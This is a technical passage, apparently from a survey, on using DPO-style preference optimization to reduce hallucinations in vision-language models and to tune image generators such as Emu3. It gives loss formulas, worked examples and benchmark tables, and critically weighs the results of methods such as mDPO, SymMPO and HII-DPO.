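The method recomputes α during training, treats it as a constant when taking the gradient, and in practice limits it to between 0.3 and 0.95. With δ = 0.1 and two answers of 20 tokens each, the target margin is 4. If the chosen answer's reward is +2 and the rejected answer's is −1, the formula gives α = 2, which the limit cuts to 0.95, and the loss is almost ordinary DPO. If the rejected answer's reward has fallen to −5, the margin exceeds the target and α drops to 0.4, which weakens the push on the rejected answer.

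The team trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3 for one pass over about 320,000 preference pairs, with β = 0.1. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose at first, declined after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the rejected reward reached −25. Under ACPO, the chosen reward ended near +10 and the rejected reward near −20. On POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are absent, the larger model scored 88.5 before training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO. On MM-IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about images, the corresponding scores were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.57.

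These curves do not show displacement as Razin and colleagues defined it. A chosen reward of +2 with β = 0.1 means a log-ratio of +20, so the chosen answers were still far likelier than under the reference model. DPO lost part of an earlier gain in the likelihood of the chosen answers, and POPE fell in the same run, but this does not show that one caused the other. Setting α to 1 turns ACPO back into DPO and returns the POPE score to 86.9, which supports the view that ACPO's improvement comes from pushing rejected answers down less strongly. The preference data is proprietary, so other groups cannot repeat the comparison exactly.

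The target margin would also need adjusting for image generation. For two 576-token images, δ = 0.1 gives a target of 115, whereas ACPO reached a margin of about 30 on text answers. While the margin is below the target, α stays at its upper limit, and the method would differ little from DPO.

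## Training a model to answer truthfully about images

For vision-language understanding, the input to the loss is an image $m$ and a question $q$, and the two outputs are text answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m, q)}\right)$$

As before, only the answer's tokens count toward the log-probabilities, while the image and the question serve as context.

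Most research on this loss aims to reduce hallucinations. In this work, the rejected answer contains an error, such as the invented cat in the earlier example.

### How researchers count hallucinations

Besides POPE's yes/no questions, the experiments below rely mainly on these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | 300 requests for a detailed description | Response-level rate: share of descriptions that mention an absent object. Mention-level rate: share of mentioned objects that are absent |
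| AMBER, descriptions | Describe 1,004 images with annotated objects | Share of descriptions with a hallucination. Coverage: share of the annotated objects that the model mentions |
| AMBER, yes/no | Over 14,000 questions about objects, attributes and relations | Accuracy, and an F1 score for questions whose correct answer is "no" |
| MMHal-Bench | Questions of eight types about 96 images | GPT-4's score from 0 to 6. Answers below 3 count as hallucinated |
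| HallusionBench | 1,129 questions about 346 images, some with visual illusions | Accuracy |

A model can lower its hallucination rate by writing less. If it names only the two most obvious objects in every photograph, it will rarely be wrong, so the rate should be reported with coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the model mentions. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so a hallucination rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and a difference of a few points can be chance.

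### Four ways to build the pairs

In RLHF-V, annotators correct the wrong segments of a model's answer. The corrected answer becomes the chosen output and the original becomes the rejected one. Training gives more weight to the segments that changed.

RLAIF-V replaces the annotators with another model. The model being trained generates both answers. The second model checks the claims in each and marks the answer with fewer errors as preferred.

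POVID starts with a correct answer and has GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, insert errors to produce the rejected answer. It also blurs images to cause more hallucinations.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents OPA-DPO, which combines expert correction with on-policy data. The model generates an answer, GPT-4V corrects it with as few changes as possible, and the team fine-tunes the model on the corrected answers before DPO.

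Liu and colleagues, who developed the symmetric loss mentioned in the derivation, tested published models from all four projects. RLHF-V's base model was Muffin-13B, and the other three started from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each cell gives the result before and after preference training:

| Method | Pairs | Object HalBench, response level | MMHal-Bench score | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
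| RLHF-V | 1,400 | 53.0% → 8.5% | 2.06 → 2.60 | 41.9% → 45.8% |
| RLAIF-V | 74,800 | 56.5% → 9.9% | 2.26 → 3.04 | 41.7% → 36.8% |
| POVID | 17,000 | 56.5% → 35.9% | 2.26 → 2.28 | 41.7% → 43.3% |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 56.5% → 6.1% | 2.26 → 2.83 | 41.7% → 42.7% |

Injected errors helped least. Yang and colleagues argue that these are not the errors the model makes by itself, so training on them raises the probability of the correct answer but does little to suppress the model's typical mistakes. RLAIF-V targets those mistakes, but both of its sampled answers may contain the same one. If both mention a cat that is not there, the label cannot penalize that mistake, and the method needs many pairs to make up for such cases. RLAIF-V also lowered accuracy on HallusionBench by 5 points.

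The projects differ in their amounts of data and additions to the loss as well as the source of their pairs, so the table ranks complete methods. Results from different papers are also hard to compare, even for the same model and benchmark, because the test setup affects them. For POVID, Yang and colleagues measured a response-level hallucination rate of 50.7% on Object HalBench, 15 percentage points above Liu and colleagues' figure. Yang and colleagues' own OPA-DPO model scored 13.0% in their test and 6.1% in Liu's.

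### Why an unlikely chosen answer teaches little

A correction by a person or by GPT-4V can be much better than anything the model would write and still have little effect on the model's output. Suppose the corrected answer has a log-probability of −90 under the reference model, and the model's own faulty answer has −40. Suppose also that training with β = 0.1 raises the first by 20 and lowers the second by 20. The margin is now 4, the loss is 0.018, and the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018. The pair therefore contributes little to further training, even though the corrected answer, at −70, is still 22,000 times less likely than the faulty one, at −60.

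In the OPA-DPO paper, Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can never learn an answer whose reference probability is close to zero, because the KL divergence would grow without limit. This is true only in the limit of zero probability, which a softmax never assigns. The probability of a whole answer is also a poor test of whether it is on-policy, because even a typical long answer has a tiny probability. The average log-probability per token is more informative, and they measured it for 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. DPO alone hardly changed it, while fine-tuning followed by DPO clearly raised it.

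On the same 200 answers, fine-tuning changed the 7-billion-parameter model more than DPO did. The average KL divergence per token from the original model was 0.276 after fine-tuning alone and 0.039 after DPO alone. When DPO followed fine-tuning, with the fine-tuned model as its reference, the divergence from that reference was only 0.025. This fits Rafailov and colleagues' advice to fine-tune on the chosen outputs first when they come from another source.

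| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER, hallucinated descriptions | AMBER, coverage | Object HalBench, response level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Both | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

Each stage roughly halved the rates that remained after the other. The gain may not come from making the data on-policy, because the run without fine-tuning also missed two passes of supervised training on good answers. A control that fine-tunes on equally good answers unrelated to the pairs would separate the two explanations. Coverage also fell, so part of the improvement comes from descriptions that leave more out. On POPE's hardest questions, precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6% but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%, because the model answered "yes" less often.

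### Pairs that are too easy

Automatic methods can produce a very large number of pairs, but in many of these the rejected answer is obviously wrong. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, studied this problem with BPO, a dataset of 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers come from injected errors and from prompts that weaken the influence of the image. They split held-out pairs into four groups by difficulty and tracked the implicit rewards during training. The rewards grew quickly for the easy groups and lagged for the hard ones.

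Training on this dataset also damaged abilities unrelated to hallucination. GQA tests reasoning about objects and their relations in photographs, and SEED-Bench has 14,000 multiple-choice questions about images.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER, hallucinated descriptions | Object HalBench, response level | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 66.1% |
| Plain DPO | 35.7% | 43.3% | 45.3% | 57.8% |
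| DA-DPO | 28.0% | 39.7% | 59.8% | 64.8% |

A loss of almost 17 points on GQA is severe but not typical of DPO. The plain DPO row is for a published model that Qiu and colleagues downloaded rather than trained. When they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B themselves on 10,000 pairs from another dataset, VLFeedback, GQA fell only to 59.8% and SEED-Bench to 63.5%. With the 13-billion-parameter model and BPO, GQA fell by 2 points but SEED-Bench fell by 14. The damage thus depends heavily on the data and the model, and a single general benchmark can miss it.

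DA-DPO estimates how easy each pair is from two scores. The first is how much better the chosen answer fits the image than the rejected one according to CLIP. The second is how much likelier the chosen answer is under an existing vision-language model. The method converts both to a scale from 0 to 1, averages them with weights that reflect how often each score ranks the training pairs correctly, and adds 1. The result, $\hat\beta$, multiplies the margin:

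$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DA}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat\beta\,[\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)]\big)$$

Qiu and colleagues describe this as giving easy pairs less weight, but that is true only after the margin has grown. For an easy pair with $\hat\beta$ = 1.9 and a hard one with 1.1, the slopes of the loss at a margin of zero are 0.95 and 0.55, so the easy pair has more weight. At a margin of 1, the slopes are 0.25 and 0.27, and at a margin of 2 they are 0.04 and 0.11. The model therefore learns the easy pairs early, and more of the later training goes to the hard ones.

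Deleting the easy pairs worked less well. Removing the easiest half of BPO raised GQA from 45.3% to 56.3%, but SEED-Bench fell further, to 52.2%. Harder pairs did not always give better results, either. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate model on each quarter of the data, grouped by difficulty. When CLIP measured difficulty, the response-level rate on Object HalBench was 41.3% for the hardest quarter and 52.7% for the easiest. When the vision-language model measured it, there was no clear trend. They suspect that the hardest quarter contains mislabeled pairs, in which the "wrong" answer is correct.

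The difficulty estimate is also less robust than they suggest. Replacing CLIP with a larger model of the same kind lowered the SEED-Bench score from 64.8% to 56.2%, slightly below that of plain DPO. Changing the vision-language model as well raised it to 65.5%.

### When the model learns without the image

The DPO loss doesn't require the model to use the image. If the rejected answers in a dataset usually mention more objects than the chosen ones, the policy can lower the loss on nearly every pair by making each additional object less likely, regardless of what the image shows. The model would then invent fewer objects, but it would also leave out more of the objects that are in the image.

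In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once normally and once with every image removed from the training data. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about as well as the other, or slightly better, so what the model learned from DPO about these answers apparently came from the text.

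The result is striking, but it comes from one small model and 96 questions. It shows that the images added nothing measurable to preference training, but not that the trained model ignores images when it answers. The model could get the same scores by learning from text alone to be more cautious. More data of the same kind did not help plain DPO on this benchmark, which is what one would expect if the problem is that training does not make use of the image.

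Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the ordinary loss. The first keeps the chosen answer fixed and compares it under the original image $m$ and a damaged image $m'$, which is a random crop of less than 20% of the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m', q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m', q)}\right)$$

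The text is the same on both sides, so a preference based on text alone cannot lower this term.

The second term is an anchor, which pushes the implicit reward of the chosen answer above a constant δ, set to zero in the main experiments:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)} - \delta\right)$$

The anchor term is a remedy for likelihood displacement. The two runs in the earlier example had the same DPO loss, although the chosen reward was +0.15 in run A and −0.30 in run B. The anchor loss is higher for run B (0.854) than for run A (0.621).

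Wang and colleagues trained two models for three passes with β = 0.1 and LoRA:

| | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER, hallucinated descriptions | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, before training | 2.11 | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before training | 2.19 | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
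| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Some of Bunny's gain reflects shorter or vaguer descriptions, since its coverage fell by 8 points. LLaVA's improvement is real, since its coverage stayed above its starting value. The image term mattered more than the anchor. Adding only the image term to DPO lowered Bunny's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 44.3% to 34.3%, while adding only the anchor lowered it to 40.3%. On MMHal-Bench, the largest change was on questions with a false premise about the image, where the average score was 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. Scores on questions about attributes fell slightly, from 3.25 to 3.08, but each question type has only about a dozen questions.

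Using an unrelated photograph instead of a crop as the damaged image raised the response-level rate from 27.0% to 40.7%. An unrelated photograph is too easy to tell apart from the right one, so the model can satisfy the term without using the image's details.

The original mDPO experiments did not measure general abilities. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) later measured them for LLaVA-1.5-7B in *HII-DPO* and found that mDPO training had lowered accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, from 58.2% to 47.3%. Training that makes a model more faithful about objects can therefore also make it worse at reading text in images.

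### Symmetric pairs

mDPO's image term is one of the losses that leave out the ratio of partition functions. There is also a practical weakness. The policy can lower the term by recognizing damaged images and making every answer less likely for them, without reading the intact image any better.

SymMPO, Liu and colleagues' symmetric method, avoids both problems by comparing two answers under one image at a time. It pairs each image $m$ with the most similar other image in the dataset, $m'$, and uses the correct answers to both, $y$ and $y'$:

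$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sym}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m,y) - \hat r(m,y')\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r(m',y') - \hat r(m',y)\big)$$

The symmetry also prevents the model from lowering the loss by using the text alone. If the implicit reward ignored the image, the two differences would be $a$ and $-a$. The two loss terms would then add up to 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386, their sum before training, if both texts had the same reward, and to more if one had a higher reward than the other.

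The full method also includes the ordinary DPO loss, an anchor for each image, and a small penalty when the two margins differ. To build the pairs, the team had one model caption each image and a second model, DeepSeek-V3, compare sampled answers with the caption, sort their claims into correct and incorrect ones, and write a good and a bad answer from them. Training DPO and mDPO on the same 21,400 prompts with the same settings gives a rare controlled comparison:

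| LLaVA-1.5-7B | HallusionBench accuracy | Object HalBench, response level | MMHal-Bench score | AMBER, yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.7% | 56.5% | 2.26 | 71.8% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 12.9% | 2.44 | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 42.8% | 19.9% | 2.71 | 80.6% |
| SymMPO | 44.3% | 19.5% | 2.89 | 82.6% |

SymMPO beat mDPO on every measure in the table, though only barely on Object HalBench. Plain DPO was clearly better than both on that benchmark, including with the 13-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues suspect that their automatic captions miss fine visual details, which matter more in long descriptions than in yes/no questions. This explanation is incomplete, because plain DPO was also trained on answers based on those captions. Removing the symmetric term from SymMPO slightly lowered the response-level rate, from 19.5% to 18.1%, but raised the mention-level rate from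 9.7% to 10.6%.

Losses that leave out the ratio of partition functions can still work. In *MCM-DPO*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write alt-text, the short image descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind users. The input includes the text of the social media post. Six of the seven terms in their loss compare rewards under different images, different posts or both, but the loss still outperformed DPO on their test sets from Twitter and Pinterest.

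### Context blindness

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measured how much a trained model's preferences depend on part of the input. Let $x$ be the full input and $x'$ the same input with something removed. Contextual Preference Gain (CPG) is the difference between the two margins:

$$\mathrm{CPG}(x, x') = \big[\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big] - \big[\hat r(x',y_w) - \hat r(x',y_l)\big]$$

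If the margin is 2.0 with the full input and 1.9 with the reduced one, CPG is 0.1, and the removed part contributed almost nothing to the margin. In the main experiments, the removed part is a correct caption that accompanies the image, not the image itself. The team trained the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen2-VL with DPO and with two variants, then measured CPG on 2,000 training examples. For all three, most values were near zero. Across models, higher CPG correlated with fewer hallucinations, but this does not show that one causes the other.

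Their method, C²-DPO, trains on CPG directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) - \lambda_c \log \sigma\big(\mathrm{CPG}(x,x')\big) + \lambda_u\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x')$$

Without the last term, the policy could raise CPG by ranking the answers wrongly when the caption is missing. Qwen2-VL hallucinated more on Object HalBench with either added term alone than with neither.

The training data came from SENTINEL, a dataset of preference pairs with a caption for each image. The results for Qwen2-VL separate the effect of the captions from that of the new loss:

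| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER, hallucinated descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.1% | 35.5% |
| DPO without captions | 6.0% | 39.9% |
| DPO with captions | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| C²-DPO, caption removed in $x'$ | 1.6% | 16.1% |
| C²-DPO, noise added to the image in $x'$ | 1.7% | 18.1% |
| C²-DPO, image removed in $x'$ | 1.6% | 18.2% |

Most of the improvement came from adding captions to the training input. The share of descriptions with an error then fell further, from 2.5% to 1.6%. Ko and colleagues describe this as a 36% reduction, but on a benchmark of 300 descriptions it is about three fewer. General abilities hardly changed.

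The last two rows are the most relevant to neglect of the image. When CPG measured dependence on the image itself, AMBER results were slightly worse than with ordinary DPO on the same data. Ko and colleagues attribute this to damaging the image, which removes the main evidence for an answer and leaves little to compare. C²-DPO therefore teaches a model to use a helpful caption, but getting it to depend on the image remains harder. The method also needs good captions. When the team randomly masked half of the captions during training, the response-level rate rose to 8.4%, compared with 6.0% for DPO without captions.

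### Images with an object removed

A photograph of a kitchen usually contains a sink, so a model can often mention one correctly without looking. Yang and colleagues, in the HII-DPO paper, test this by removing the sink. Their procedure has three steps:

1. An object detector finds an object from one of 80 common categories and masks it. It repeats this until it no longer detects the object.
2. The vision-language model describes the masked image ten times.
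3. The image stays in the collection if at least five of the ten descriptions mention the missing object.

The Masked-Object-Hallucination (MOH) benchmark consists of about 800 images that fooled every model the team tried. Models must say whether the missing object is visible and describe the image. Typical errors are reporting a missing sink in a bathroom, a missing boat at the waterfront or a missing train on a railroad.

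To build the training data for HII-DPO, the team masked photos from a separate collection and sampled descriptions of them from the model itself. They looked for pairs of descriptions that begin identically and diverge at one sentence, where one continuation is accurate and the other mentions an object the detector cannot find. The pairs are therefore on-policy, and the difference within each pair is small and falls where the error occurs. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss, with the masked image as the input for both answers.

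The team also tried using the masked images as mDPO uses damaged ones, comparing the same answer under the original and the masked image. The last row here is for the SENTINEL data with these comparisons added. VQAv2 tests general question answering about photographs.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER, hallucinated descriptions | MOH, wrong "yes" answers | MOH, wrong descriptions | VQAv2 accuracy |
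|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7% | 35.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| mDPO | 30.7% | 27.5% | 50.7% | 53.2% | – |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 14.6% | 38.3% | 38.8% | 78.4% |
| HII-DPO | 4.0% | 13.5% | 28.1% | 18.8% | 77.8% |
| SENTINEL plus masked images as negatives | 1.5% | 6.7% | 13.5% | 8.6% | 77.0% |

Standard benchmarks understated how often models mention objects that aren't in the image. SENTINEL's model mentioned an absent object in 5.5% of descriptions on Object HalBench, but in 38.8% when the scene strongly suggested that object. HII-DPO halved the latter rate, but its model still answered "yes" to 28% of the questions about missing objects. At 13 billion parameters, its model did so for 44%, compared with 39% for an earlier method called Re-Align.

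The last row has by far the lowest hallucination rates, even though its image comparison leaves out the ratio of partition functions. It also scores a little over a point lower than SENTINEL alone on VQAv2 and on a science test. According to the paper, this is because the loss lowers the probability of the whole answer for the masked image, including the parts that are still true. If only the sink is masked, the model also learns to say less about the stove. Such a model tends to write shorter, more cautious descriptions, and without coverage figures the table can't show how much of the reduction in hallucination comes from this.

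Two features of the test favor the method. The training and benchmark images come from different photo collections, but the same procedure masked both, so a trained model may partly have learned to respond cautiously to masked images. The detector also determines which objects are present. Lowering its confidence threshold from 0.35 to 0.25 raised the response-level rate on Object HalBench from 4.0% to 7.2%, because false detections put errors into the pairs.

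### Details the model does not see

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that training should emphasize details the model misses in an image. Some methods instead give more weight to answer tokens whose probability changes most when the image is blurred, but those tokens name things the model already picks up from the image. If a chosen answer mentions "ships" in the distance and blurring the image barely changes that word's probability, the model may be predicting it from context.

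Their method, UE-DPO, first finds the token $\hat a$ that the model would predict from a blurred image. It then compares the logits of $\hat a$ and the actual token $a$ when the model receives the clear image:

$$u = z(\hat a \mid \text{clear image}) - z(a \mid \text{clear image})$$

A high value means that the model favors the guess even when given the evidence. Among the 40% of tokens in the chosen answer that depend least on the image, those with high $u$ get a larger weight, up to 1.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the rejected answer, the method reduces the penalty on tokens that depend on the image but have high $u$, because some of them describe real objects. The weights apply to the policy's log-probabilities but not to the reference model's, so the margin is not zero at the start of training and the initial loss may differ from 0.693.

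With 5,700 pairs from a larger release of the RLHF-V data, the team trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL:

| | Object HalBench, response level | MMHal-Bench score | AMBER, hallucinated descriptions | AMBER, yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.2% | 2.62 | 44.4% | 90.0% |
| DPO | 30.6% | 2.53 | 22.6% | 86.2% |
| UE-DPO | 16.7% | 3.05 | 14.7% | 85.1% |

Most of UE-DPO's benefit comes from weighting the tokens of the chosen answers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, weighting only these tokens lowered the share of hallucinated descriptions on AMBER from 22.9% to 17.1%, while weighting only the rejected answers' tokens lowered it to 21.7%. UE-DPO's advantage over plain DPO shrinks with better data. With 16,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, the share was 13.4% for DPO and 12.5% for UE-DPO.

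Yes/no accuracy falls for the same reason that OPA-DPO's does on POPE. The models say "yes" less often, so they make fewer false claims but also deny objects that are there. Zhang and colleagues point to another limit. In one of their examples, the method correctly gives extra weight to the words "other people", which refer to tiny figures in the background. If the image encoder does not resolve such figures, the extra weight cannot teach the model to see them and may only teach it to mention people in similar scenes.

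## Applying the loss to image generation over visual tokens

When a model generates images, the caption is the prompt and the image is the output. An autoregressive generator writes the image as a sequence of visual tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$, so the DPO loss keeps its form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^w_t \mid x, z^w_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^w_t \mid x, z^w_{<t})} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^l_t \mid x, z^l_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^l_t \mid x, z^l_{<t})}\right)$$

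At each position, the softmax gives every codebook entry an exact probability, and the loss uses the probability of the entry that the image has there.

A person or an automatic judge looks at the decoded image, but the loss is computed only on the integer token IDs. DPO can therefore change which tokens the model generates but not how the frozen decoder turns them into pixels. If the decoder blurs every small face, both images in a pair have the same defect, and the preference label doesn't reflect it.

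Classifier-free guidance can amplify the effect of training beyond what the log-ratios measure. The loss uses the logits computed with the prompt, $l_c$, while sampling normally uses $l_u + s\,(l_c - l_u)$, where $l_u$ are the logits computed without the prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. If training raises a token's $l_c$ by 0.1 and leaves $l_u$ unchanged, guidance with $s = 5$ raises the guided logit by 0.5. If both rise by 0.1, the guided logit rises by only 0.1. A policy that is still close to the reference model in KL divergence can therefore produce visibly different images.

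### Models with continuous image features

Qu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SILMM*, applied DPO to models with discrete tokens and to one with continuous features, DreamLLM. DreamLLM's language model outputs 64 feature vectors, which a diffusion model uses to generate the image. The language model always outputs the same vectors for the same prompt, so there are no alternatives to compare, and it has no softmax to assign the vectors a probability.

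To get different samples, Qu and colleagues switched on dropout in some of the language model's layers during generation. To get a probability, they assumed that the features follow a Gaussian distribution centered on the model's output. Let $H$ and $H_r$ be the outputs of the policy and the reference model for a prompt, $H_w$ and $H_l$ the chosen and rejected features, and $v$ the variance in every dimension. The log-probability of $H_w$ under the policy is then $-\|H - H_w\|^2/2v$ plus a constant. The constants cancel in the loss:

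$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{2v}\Big[\|H_r - H_w\|^2 - \|H - H_w\|^2 - \|H_r - H_l\|^2 + \|H - H_l\|^2\Big]\right)$$

Suppose each feature matrix is a single number, with $H_r = 0$, $H_w = 1$, $H_l = -1$ and $\beta/2v = 1$. If training moves the policy's output to 0.5, the bracket is 1 − 0.25 − 1 + 2.25 = 2, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127.

The Gaussian is an assumption about the model. Under it, the bracket simplifies to $2\,(H - H_r)\cdot(H_w - H_l)$, which keeps growing even after the output moves past the chosen features. This is the simplest form of likelihood displacement. At $H = 5$, for example, the margin is 20, but the output is 4 away from the chosen features, up from 1 at the start.

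Qu and colleagues then replaced the squared distance with a general distance function $k$, which gives their kernel-based continuous DPO (KC-DPO):

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\gamma\,\big[k(H_r, H_w) - k(H, H_w) - k(H_r, H_l) + k(H, H_l)\big]\Big)$$

The choice of $k$ determines whether the method works. On prompts about color, shape and texture, DreamLLM scored 22.9 before training and 23.7 after training with Euclidean distance between the full feature matrices, the version closest to the derivation. Averaging the 64 vectors into one before measuring the distance raised the score to 26.8, and switching to cosine distance raised it to 34.9. Cosine distance may do better partly because it compares only directions and has an upper limit, which keeps the margin from growing indefinitely. KC-DPO is therefore better seen as a useful heuristic than as DPO with an approximate probability.

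Diffusion and flow-matching image generators, which turn noise into an image over many steps, need another substitute for the likelihood. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linear-DPO* that the standard objective suits these models poorly because they learn by regression instead of predicting discrete tokens. They replace the sigmoid-based term with a linear one that continues to drive updates throughout training, and they update the reference model with a moving average of the policy.

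### What the image benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Short prompts about one object, two objects, counts, colors, positions, and which object has which color | Share of images that match the prompt, from 0 to 1 |
| T2I-CompBench | Prompts that combine objects and attributes. The extended version, T2I-CompBench++, has 8,000 | For color, shape and texture, the score of a model that answers questions about the image |
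| DPG-Bench | 1,065 long descriptions, averaging 84 tokens | Score from a question-answering model, out of 100 |
| TIFA | 4,081 prompts with 25,829 prepared questions | Score from a question-answering model, out of 100 |
| FID on COCO | 30,000 captions of photographs | Statistical distance between generated images and real photographs. Lower is better |

The first four metrics test whether an image fits its prompt. FID compares the whole set of generated images with a set of reference images, so it reflects both realism and variety, but not whether each image matches its caption. None of the five measures whether people like the images.

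### Emu3 and pairs from human votes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to Emu3, an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained from scratch on text, images and video. Its single softmax covers 184,622 entries, 32,768 of them visual tokens. The tokenizer shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 8, so a 512 × 512 image takes 4,096 tokens and a 720 × 720 image takes 8,100.

They prepared and trained the model in this order:

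1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on high-quality images, with the loss on visual tokens only and the resolution raised from 512 to 720 pixels.
2. Use this model to generate 8 to 10 images for each prompt. The prompts came from users.
3. Have three people score each image for visual appeal and fit to the prompt.
4. Take the highest-scoring image as the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected output.
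5. Train on the visual tokens saved during step 2, minimizing the DPO loss together with the ordinary next-token cross-entropy loss.

Saving the sampled tokens matters because decoding an image and encoding it again does not reliably return the same sequence. The encoder's vector for a patch can be closer to a different codebook entry than to the one the model chose. Training on the new sequence would adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never sampled. The first logged loss would still be 0.693, so the problem would not show up there. Photographs have no original tokens, so they have to be encoded when they are used as chosen images.

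Ten images form 45 possible pairs, and this procedure keeps only the pair made up of the best and worst images. Voters are least likely to have ranked those two in the wrong order, but the finer comparisons go unused. Because each image has 8,100 tokens, the choice of β also matters more than it does for short answers. The Emu3 team does not report β, the number of pairs, or the weight of the cross-entropy term.

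The automatic results were mixed:

| | Emu3 | Emu3-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench | 80.60 | 81.60 |
| GenEval, expanded prompts | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GenEval, original prompts | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| T2I-CompBench color, expanded prompts | 0.791 | 0.754 |
| T2I-CompBench color, original prompts | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| T2I-CompBench texture, original prompts | 0.618 | 0.548 |
| FID on COCO | 12.8 | 19.3 |

"Expanded" means that GPT-4V rewrote the short prompts as longer ones, which suit a model trained mostly on detailed captions. The GenEval score fell by only 0.02, but T2I-CompBench scores for color, shape and texture also fell with both kinds of prompt, so the drops are unlikely to all be due to chance.

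In a test with 100 prompts and three human raters per prompt, the raters preferred the images made after DPO for both visual quality and prompt following. They used much the same criteria as the people who had labeled the training pairs, so the test shows that the model learned the preferences in those labels.

The team suggests that its preference data emphasized overall aesthetic quality, which the automatic metrics do not measure. This is plausible for FID because COCO consists of ordinary photographs, and more polished images can be further from them even if people like them more. A loss of variety, which the team did not measure, would also raise FID. The explanation fits GenEval and T2I-CompBench less well, because those benchmarks test prompt following, which the human raters thought had improved. People may judge an attractive image as more accurate than it is, or DPO may have helped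 with the users' prompts but not with short, formulaic ones.

The team also generated the two models' images at different resolutions, 512 × 512 for Emu3 and 720 × 720 for Emu3-DPO, which may account for some of the change in every row of the table. The cross-entropy term is another confounder, because it trains the model directly on the best of 8 to 10 samples. Nobody has published a run of Emu3 that separates these effects. *Emu3.5* (Emu3.5 team, 2025) presents the next model in the series, which received large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining.

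### SILMM and a model that grades its own images

Human votes are expensive, and a unified model can already answer questions about images. Qu and colleagues use this ability to make preference pairs without people or an outside judge. Each round of SILMM has five steps:

1. The model writes 16,000 prompts. For attributes and layouts it supplies objects, colors, numbers and positions, which templates combine. For actions and more complex scenes it imitates examples.
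2. It generates several images for each prompt.
3. It splits the prompt into yes/no questions. For "a pancake on the left of a pasta", these are whether there is a pancake, whether there is a pasta, and whether the pancake is on the left.
4. It answers the questions for each image. The image's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the questions.
5. It trains on high-scoring images against low-scoring ones, with ordinary DPO for discrete tokens and KC-DPO for continuous features.

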